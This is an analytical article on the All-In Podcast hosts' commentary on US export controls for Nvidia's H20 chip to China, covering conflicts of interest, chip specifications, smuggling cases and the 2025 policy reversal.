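# The All-In Podcast on Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China in 2025

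## The H20 chip, US export controls and the hosts of the All-In Podcast

The All-In Podcast is a weekly American talk show about technology, business and politics. Its hosts are the investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for China, to stay under US performance limits. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, lifted the ban in July, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. The hosts discussed these decisions on air while Sacks was helping to make the policy as the White House adviser on artificial intelligence.

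Nvidia makes better chips than the H20, which is poor for some purposes. The argument over it depends on what it does well and on whether the United States can make AI safer, or keep its lead, by deciding who gets chips.

### The hosts and their interests

Before the show, Sacks worked at PayPal, the payments company, and founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Palihapitiya runs the investment firm Social Capital, Friedberg invests in science and agriculture companies, and Calacanis, who invests in early-stage start-ups, moderates. They started the show in 2020, and by late 2025 listeners were downloading it six million times a month, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

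President-elect Donald Trump chose Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024, as Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Sacks was legally a special government employee, a temporary adviser who may keep a private job because he serves at most 130 days in any 365. He stayed a general partner at Craft and kept co-hosting the podcast. Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter in which Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. They calculated that he reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked only business days. The first date fell before the July reversal, and the second before the August revenue share. Craft said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit,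 but the number of days he had worked was not public.

Sacks gave up his post as AI and crypto czar in March 2026, an administration official confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House. Friedberg is also a member. In September, Sacks was still shaping AI policy from the council and had direct access to Trump, according to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Palihapitiya was mentioned that month for a new AI czar job, which went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

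Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025. Alongside them, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto positions, and Axios (2025) reported in June that he was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments in his disclosures, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings classed 438 of those 449 as software or hardware companies. These holdings are harder to judge because the filings gave neither the value of the stakes nor the dates of the sales. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*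 (2025). Sacks answered on the podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising holdings and that the job had cost him money.

This evidence is weaker for the H20 than the totals suggest. It does not show that Sacks owns Nvidia shares. An American start-up that rents Nvidia chips does not obviously benefit when Nvidia ships H20s to China, and could pay more if supply is tight. The case for a conflict rests on the general argument that anything that expands the AI industry raises the value of a portfolio of AI companies.

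Sacks's closeness to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more directly relevant to the chip. The two had not met before Sacks joined the administration, and people who knew them told The New York Times that they formed a tight bond in the spring of 2025. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had developed his thinking by talking to many people, and Nvidia said that its main contact on chip exports was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 23 July 2025 the podcast co-hosted the Washington event at which Trump presented his AI Action Plan, and its hosts interviewed guests including Huang on stage, as Goldman described in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). All-In had earlier offered sponsors a private reception and other access for $1 million each. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, intervened to stop the show from being the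 sole host. Sacks's spokeswoman said that the reception never took place and that All-In lost money on the event.

Palihapitiya had a financial interest in Groq, a chip start-up whose first big backer was his firm, Social Capital. Groq's processors do only inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Groq competed with Nvidia for that work, so for nearly all of 2025 Palihapitiya had money in a rival. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal that CNBC put at about $20 billion. Palihapitiya's comments about Nvidia in April and August 2025 came before that payout.

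### How the controls reached the H20

US export controls forbid the sale of listed technologies to certain countries without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS extended the controls to AI chips in October 2022. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the aim was to keep advanced processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies.

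The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and the other, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for how fast the chip could exchange data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, met both, and so did its successor, the H100. Nvidia then sold China the H800, an H100 with the same arithmetic speed for AI work but with its links cut from 900 to about 400 gigabytes per second, which put it below the second threshold. Slower links are a nuisance when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

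BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test for links between chips and instead limited "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips scoring 4,800 or above needed a licence for China. A lower tier began at 2,400, and a test of performance per square millimetre stopped designers from getting round the limit with clusters of small, dense chips. Nvidia now needed a licence to sell the H800 to China. It responded with the H20, which has a total processing performance of 2,368.

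That is 32 points below the lower threshold, and plainly deliberate. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, so Nvidia kept that high. It also gave the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links that it had slowed down in the H800.

People disagreed about whether this was evasion or compliance, and the statements of Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, also varied. In December 2023 she warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the export limits, she would control it the next day. Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, as long as it didn't sell its best ones there. BIS allowed H20 sales to China throughout 2024. That December it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors,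 but the restriction covered only memory sold separately, so the same memory could still go to China inside an H20.

### What the chip can do

The H100 figures here come from Nvidia's data sheet for the server version of the chip and exclude the doubling that Nvidia quotes for models with many zeros in them. The H20 figures come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which published them in November 2023.

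| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119 percent of its memory bandwidth, and which of these matters depends on the task.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a chip fetches from memory and does arithmetic with. In training, the chip works on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches in thousands of calculations. Fetching the parameters is easily fast enough, so processor speed is what limits training. Measured by processor speed, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

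Writing text is different because the model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read all the parameters again, and it does only about two operations with each.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, so 70 gigabytes in all. It fits on either chip. The most tokens per second that a single chip can write for one user is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

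- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

Memory keeps the H20's token output far below what its processors could handle. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the processors could manage some 2,100 tokens per second if memory could supply data fast enough. The H20 is still about a fifth faster at generating tokens than the chip that may not be sold to China.

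Popular accounts tend to leave out that a commercial service answers many users at once. One pass through the parameters can serve all of them, so bandwidth matters less with each user added. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100 can serve nearly 300 and write almost seven times as many tokens in total. Real systems fall somewhere between the single-user case and this one. The chip also has to store and re-read a separate record of each user's conversation, which makes memory matter more when the texts are long, as they are for models that reason at length before answering. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 at inference for small groups of users and long outputs, but not in general.

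Training and inference also overlap more than the 2023 rule assumed. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write many answers and then adjust the model based on how good those answers are. Much of that work is text generation, so a chip that is good at inference also helps with this part of training.

### Compute-based AI security

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute-based AI security means limiting dangerous uses of AI by controlling and tracking who has advanced chips. The approach appeals mostly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy a data set or a published method, and nobody can take the copy back. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why chips are different in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

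Large collections of chips can be detected because a data centre that trains a leading model fills big buildings and draws as much power as a town. Chips can also be withheld because they are physical goods that two companies can't hold at the same time. A regulator can count them to estimate what their owner could train or run. Very few firms can make them: Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government therefore needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies to control the supply.

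The H20 complicates nearly all of this because the 2023 rule measured chips by how much arithmetic they can do. By that measure, an H20 has a seventh of the capacity of an H100, yet it is slightly more useful for generating text for a few users at a time. This matters for security because someone who steals a model, or downloads one for free, doesn't need to train it further but does need chips to run it.

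Withholding chips, too, works only until they are sold, since no one can recall a chip from a data centre in Shenzhen. It also fails when there is diversion, meaning that controlled chips reach Chinese users through intermediaries or smuggling. *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), from The Long Game Podcast, recounts that in December 2026 members of Congress were questioning Huang about whether a company called Megaspeed had funnelled Nvidia chips to China, weeks after Nvidia's board had pushed him out and then reinstated him at Trump's urging.

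Sacks and Huang's market-share argument is that selling US chips abroad keeps developers dependent on US technology and denies revenue to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. If they are right, strict controls erode the small supplier base that makes control possible.

### The decisions of 2025

- **13 January:** The outgoing Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits chip sales to most of the world.
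- **9 April:** The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China; Nvidia discloses this on 15 April.
- **13 May:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **14 July:** Nvidia announces that the government has promised it licences for the H20; AMD gets the same assurance for its MI308 chip.
- **31 July:** China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20.
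- **11 August:** Trump confirms press reports that the government will take 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from these sales.
- **8 December:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the government.

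## April 2025: the ban on H20 sales and the hosts' case for it

The licence requirement of 9 April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to neighbouring chips, or a combination of the two. It did not use arithmetic speed, the measure behind the 2023 rule. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Also on 9 April, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government issued no licences until August, although the requirement was not formally a ban.

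Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20s in stock and parts it had already committed to buy, which lost most of their value because Nvidia had made the chip for China. The charge did not include lost sales. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. In the same quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

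The hosts discussed the ban for about 20 minutes in the 19 April 2025 episode of All-In, *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*. None of the four argued against it, though Calacanis relayed objections from two absent investors. Only the guest, the comedian Tim Dillon, spoke in favor of selling the chips. He jokingly proposed keeping China dependent on American chips and hiding surveillance in them. The first part of his proposal is close to the argument that Sacks and Huang made in July.

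### Sacks's defence of the ban

Calacanis asked Sacks for the official story. Sacks began by crediting the first Trump administration with keeping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, out of China. (Washington did this by pressing the Dutch government to withhold an export licence from ASML.) He then described how a series of controls and redesigns led from the H100 to the H800 and then the H20.

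He said the trouble with the H20 was its high memory bandwidth, 20 percent more than the H100's. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed, he said, for two newer techniques, reinforcement learning and "test-time compute" (the computing a model does while it works out an answer). He concluded, "I think there's a view that this chip is just frankly too good," but did not say whose view it was.

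Sacks's figure is right, but his general point doesn't hold for a service with many simultaneous users. His reasoning also differs from the reason Nvidia reported to investors, which was a concern about supercomputers, where thousands of chips work together. Sacks was talking about what each chip is good at.

He then asked the critics whether they opposed export controls in general or just wanted the line in a different place. If China offered to pay extra for millions of GB200s, Nvidia's best product at the time, he asked, "would you sell them everything?" Anyone who says no has accepted that some technologies are too sensitive to sell, and is only arguing about where to draw the line.

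This argument works against someone who opposes all controls. It is much weaker against someone who would ban the GB200 but sell the H20, which was roughly Sacks's own position three months later. For that person, the case for banning the H20 depends on how good the chip is and what China would do without it, and Sacks had argued only about how good it is.

Sacks was firmest on enforcement. When Dillon asked who sets up the front companies that buy chips for China, Sacks said it was either the Chinese government or businesses in China. He also blamed Western companies that look the other way because it pays, and cited the line, usually attributed to Lenin, about capitalists selling the rope for their own hanging. He said the controls needed fewer loopholes and more monitoring and inspection. He thought BIS was one of the few understaffed parts of the government, an unusual view for a member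 of the administration to express while Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was shrinking federal agencies.

Sacks's main example of evasion involved TSMC, not Nvidia. He said TSMC had made about three million chips that went into Huawei's Ascend processors, on an order that it believed came from another company. He thought TSMC was being fined for it, but the Reuters article that All-In (2025) linked in the show notes reported only that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

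### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Calacanis relayed an objection from Bill Gurley and Gavin Baker, both technology investors and friends of the show. They argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, China would have to make its own, and that it would be better to keep selling it weaker ones. Baker said such bans would all but guarantee that America loses in AI.

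Friedberg replied that China was going to develop its own advanced chips anyway. He cited a $37 billion Chinese programme, begun the year before, to develop three-nanometre chips, and a seven-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made for a Huawei phone. He said China also claimed to have its own EUV system. If China's effort goes ahead with or without H20s, a ban does the United States little harm, and the remaining question is whether it holds back Chinese companies that build and use AI in the meantime.

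Some of his evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Without EUV machines, SMIC had to make the phone chip with the older kind of lithography machine, exposing each layer several times, which is slow and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it. TSMC made some of Huawei's AI processors in Taiwan, so those processors are weak evidence of what China can make for itself.

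Calacanis pressed Friedberg on whether a ban would speed up China's chip effort, but the conversation moved on before he answered. That was the part of the objection he needed to answer. State funding shows that China wants its own chips, but Huawei also needs customers, and a Chinese cloud company that can buy H20s has less reason to put up with Huawei's hardware and software. We can't judge how much that matters from the size of the government's programme.

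Palihapitiya supported the ban. He said the technology was hard enough that losing access would slow China "quite a bit". He cited a 2017 plan by China's State Council to lead the world in AI by 2030, with milestones in 2020 and 2025. But he focused more on Nvidia, which he accused of working around the rules "at every turn" and of not acting in the interest of the United States. Calacanis had just reminded listeners that Palihapitiya had a stake in Groq, a competitor of Nvidia.

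### The 47 percent claim

Palihapitiya cited a chart of Nvidia's revenue, about 47 percent of which, he said, "goes to China and Chinese related countries". He imagined a new "Acme Corp" in Bhutan, Cambodia, Vietnam or Singapore ordering several hundred million dollars' worth of chips. The paperwork is fine, so Nvidia fills the order without looking further. He argued that those countries have no AI industry that could use so many chips, so the chips must be going to Chinese users.

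The number matches Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, if one adds up three places:

| Where Nvidia billed the customer | Revenue ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 46.9% |
| Singapore | 23.7 | 18.1% |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 15.8% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 13.1% |
| All other countries | 7.9 | 6.0% |

Singapore, Taiwan and China together make up 47.0 percent, and Palihapitiya spoke later in the episode of "three Asian countries". His sum is right, but it doesn't mean what he said it meant, because these are the places where Nvidia sends the invoice. Nvidia said in the report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere. Less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. In May 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, added that US-based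 customers had placed over 99 percent of the orders billed to Singapore for its H100, H200 and Blackwell data-centre chips. Taiwan's share has an equally ordinary explanation, since manufacturers there build Nvidia's chips into servers for cloud companies around the world.

The report shows that 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in China, who could legally buy H20s, gaming chips and other products. Bhutan, Cambodia and Vietnam are not listed separately but are included in the last row, along with Japan, India and all of Europe.

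This doesn't clear Nvidia of the more modest charge. An invoice address can't show where a chip ends up, and the assurances about Nvidia's customers come from Nvidia itself. Palihapitiya made a stronger argument when he returned to the subject and asked for less. He said that China, which had just restricted its rare earth exports, plainly knew which foreign factories would suffer, and that the United States ought to know as much about its chips. He even allowed that sales to Chinese users might be acceptable, as long as the government knew about them and made the decision.

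He also suspected that Chinese models kept pace with American ones because their developers were using chips bought through such companies. But DeepSeek trained at least one leading Chinese model, V3, on H800s, which Nvidia had been free to sell to China.

### What is known about diversion

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling came out two months after the episode. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports and traders' claims.

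The range is still narrow enough to test Palihapitiya's claim. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4 billion, or 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the year, and half a million would be worth $15 billion, or 11 percent. Smuggling on that scale would be a serious failure of the controls, but even $15 billion is only about a third of the $44 billion in sales billed to Singapore and Taiwan.

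The ban did not end the trade. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the ban. The buyers mostly wanted much better chips than the H20. This could mean that banning the H20 achieves little while better chips get through, or that enforcement needs more people, as Sacks concluded in April. Grunewald and Fist gave some support to the second view, noting that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

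Court cases give firmer evidence about much smaller quantities. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through intermediaries in other countries, a case the hosts discussed in their 9 August episode. In a Texas case that the department made public in December 2025, a company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, and prosecutors valued the chips the defendants had exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

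### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, resembles the Acme Corp in Palihapitiya's example. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. US authorities suspect that it passed large numbers of restricted chips to Chinese companies, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. When Palihapitiya described his imaginary customer in April, investigators were already looking into Megaspeed, a real customer of that kind, and Nvidia had not yet cut it off.

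American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, the Associated Press reported, but barred her from returning. It is still investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips Megaspeed bought never entered Singapore and went to other countries. Nvidia describes the same pattern in its annual report as a matter of invoicing, so the pattern alone proves little either way.

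The affair became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026 over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He stepped down on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). The board accepted his resignation unanimously, and its chairman told investors on a call that it did not intend to bring him back. Six days after the call, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to rehire him. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" and that Trump said he thought his own intervention had been crucial.

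On the day of his return BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence for any item under US export rules. BIS will presume that it should refuse those licences. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out. The Commerce and Justice departments' criminal investigation was still open at the end of November. By then Bloomberg had reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it may not sell to China, were in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That would be evidence that banned chips reached China, though not by itself that Megaspeed sent them.

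Jensen Huang answered in a written statement on 1 December. He said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang confidential information, he had not thought she was a spy, and the government had never warned him about her. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his claims that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". These are denials of knowledge, much like the "plausible deniability" that Palihapitiya had predicted as Nvidia's defence, so they could be true even if the chips did go to China.

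Members of two House committees then questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. After years of confidently saying that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips, he mostly replied that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* reports that the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness".

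On 3 December, Jensen Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee, which he had declined to do in June. Warren, its senior Democrat, accused him of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised "a quest for facts, not a witch hunt" and cited reports of a problem beyond smuggling, that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

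Calacanis had mentioned the same possibility in April 2025, when he guessed that middlemen were either sending chips to mainland China or letting people there use them. Before the hearings, Nvidia announced that it would hire three more compliance and security officers and require some AI data centres outside the United States to run a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool, Nvidia's main remedy, could reveal that a chip has moved to China, but not that a Chinese developer is renting one in Malaysia.

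## July 2025: the reversal and the argument for market share

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. Huang, who had met Trump at the White House a few days before, repeated the news in Beijing on the 15th. The administration kept the April rule but agreed to approve applications under it. People in the Chinese chip industry asked whether the April limits on memory bandwidth would apply to Nvidia's next chip for China, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

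### The reasons officials gave

Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the idea was to sell China enough that its developers got "addicted to the American technology stack". Sacks appeared on CNBC the same day. He said that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips, that the H20 was a "deprecated chip", and that it was important to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

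Geopolitechs reported that Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also gave a different reason for the approval, acknowledging that it was part of the trade talks over rare earths. China had restricted exports of these metals in April, and American factories needed them for magnets.

These explanations are in tension. If selling H20s holds Huawei back, the sales are good for America and China shouldn't have to give up minerals to get them. If the sales were a concession, someone in the talks thought China was getting something valuable. Both explanations could be partly true, since the two governments may have disagreed about what the chips were worth. But of the two, only the trade talks explain the timing, because Huawei was just as much of a rival in April.

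The H20 was the same chip that Sacks had called too good in April because of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia was already selling the next generation, Blackwell, when the ban began, so the H20 was no more "deprecated" in July than in April. On 16 July Huang told reporters in Beijing that high memory bandwidth made the H20 a great fit for Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, which is close to what had worried Sacks.

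Sacks came closest to explaining his change of position in a television interview later that year, posted on Dailymotion. He said there were arguments on both sides, but that selling China nothing would speed up its drive to be independent of American technology. Calacanis had made much the same argument to the hosts in April, on behalf of Gavin Baker and Bill Gurley. Sacks did not say why it persuaded him in July but not earlier.

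### Gavin Baker on the show, 19 July

Baker was the guest on the 19 July episode, *Trump vs Powell, Solving the Debt Crisis, The $10T AGI Prize*. About an hour in, he asked Sacks whether they could talk about the H20 or if Sacks would "rather not". Baker told Sacks he had been "dead right" and credited him with championing the reversal. Nobody mentioned that Sacks had defended the ban on the show three months earlier.

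Baker argued that the H20 was many years behind the best American chips but about two years ahead of Huawei's, a combination he called "devilishly clever". Chinese companies that bought it would stay behind American ones and have less reason to support a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. He took that alternative seriously because China has so much electricity. Nvidia designs its Blackwell racks to save power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips with fibre optics instead of copper, uses far more power, but China can spare it. He feared that if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it could go on to challenge Nvidia and AMD around the world.

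"Many years" was an exaggeration, since the H20 belongs to the generation just before Blackwell. Sacks made the same point more accurately when he called it "a deprecated version of the last generation". When Baker had finished, Sacks said, "I don't think I have anything to add," and the conversation went back to digital currencies. The exchange took less than three minutes. No one objected, so Sacks, an official who had helped make the decision, did not have to defend it.

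Early in the episode, before Sacks joined, Baker said that the United States had clearly reached some sort of deal with China, "rare earths" in exchange for H20s and AMD's MI308s, but he didn't raise this with Sacks.

### Huang at the Washington summit, 23 July

Four days later the hosts interviewed Huang on stage for about 20 minutes. They released the interview as part of All-In's *Winning the AI Race Part 3*. They asked him about jobs, how he allocated scarce chips, American manufacturing, robots and the pay of AI researchers. Nobody asked about the H20 or export controls, though the reversal had come nine days earlier. Huang alluded to the subject himself, joking that he had written off $5 billion worth of Hoppers (the H20's generation) and that anyone who wanted extras should call him, but the hosts didn't follow up.

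One of them did ask how big a threat Chinese AI was. Huang replied that the arrival of DeepSeek had been a win for the United States. He asked the audience to imagine that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which he called the top open models, meaning models that anyone can download, ran only on Huawei's chips. People had downloaded these models hundreds of millions of times. If they all needed Chinese hardware, he implied, it would become the world's standard. He added that "any computing platform wins because of developers", and that half of the world's developers are in China.

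That last figure is doubtful. A week earlier, in Beijing, Huang had said that 1.5 million developers in China used Nvidia's platform, a quarter of the six million that Nvidia claimed worldwide. More often he says that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, as he did in May in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). That claim is closer to the published data. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, though only 28 percent worked there. Chinese developers matter a great deal, as his argument requires, even if they make up less than half of the world's total.

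### The argument step by step

Put together, what Sacks, Baker and Huang said amounts to five premises:

1. Chinese companies prefer H20s to Huawei's chips when they can buy either.
2. Each H20 sold costs Huawei a sale, and with it money for making better chips.
3. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips stay tied to its software, and the models they release spread American technology.
4. A steady supply of American chips weakens Beijing's drive to make its own.
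5. The computing power China gains matters less than the market share America keeps.

The security critics challenged the fifth premise in August. The other premises mostly concern the chip market, and there is now more than a year of evidence on them.

### Whether Chinese buyers prefer the H20

The two-year lead Baker described is not apparent in the specifications. The figures below for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, come from SemiAnalysis.

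| | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 148 | 780 |
| Memory size (gigabytes) | 96 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Huawei's chip does arithmetic about five times as fast as the H20. The H20's only advantages are its software and a quarter more memory bandwidth. A full Huawei CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses roughly four times the electricity.

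Chinese companies wanted the H20 anyway. Geopolitechs reported that most people in the industry still thought it was the best choice for inference on performance and cost, and that companies were rushing to place orders. At the end of July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC. So the first premise was true that summer, at least for inference, though Baker was wrong about the reason.

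### Whether H20 sales cost Huawei anything

Nvidia could take a sale from Huawei only if Huawei had a chip to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SMIC, which manufactures them, was making only a few thousand wafers of AI chips a month, according to Geopolitechs. Guesses at the supply of H20s in China ran from 300,000 to a million. If these numbers were right, Huawei could sell every chip it made, and most H20s would have added to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei.

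Huawei was not short of money either. It spent about $25 billion on research in 2024, but it lacked the lithography machines and memory that export controls withheld. The three million chips from TSMC were a windfall. Each 910C combines two of them, so they were enough for about 1.5 million processors, or more than seven years of output at Kessler's rate.

Huang has a better case over the longer run. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (December 2025), he compared AI chips to 5G mobile networks. He said that policy had left Huawei with a billion phone users to itself, and that Huawei used the scale it gained at home to sell abroad. He also said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, an industry a tenth of the size would catch up in about five years. The doubling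 can't apply to Chinese chipmaking as a whole, whose output rose 22 percent in 2024 by number of chips, but it is plausible for AI chips, which started from a small base.

Huawei has grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 percent, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) puts Nvidia's shipments at 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year before. If these are shares of units, the whole market was about two million chips and Huawei supplied some 560,000 of them in six months, nearly three times what Kessler expected for all of 2025. Either his estimate was too low or Huawei overcame its limits faster than he thought possible. In both cases,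 H20s would compete with Huawei more directly now than they did then.

Most of the market share Nvidia lost went to suppliers other than Huawei, though. For the whole of 2025 Nvidia had 55 percent and Huawei 20.3 percent, according to 凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal that doesn't name the source of its figures. If they are comparable with IDC's, Nvidia lost 21 points and Huawei gained about eight. Denying revenue to Huawei would therefore not be enough to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

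### How firmly Nvidia's software holds developers

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006 and has since expanded with libraries of ready-made code. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest whatever it tuned for CUDA. Moving the training of a large model is hard because training uses thousands of chips for weeks, and unreliable software can ruin the run. Moving a finished model is much easier because engineers only need to get one fixed set of calculations working well.

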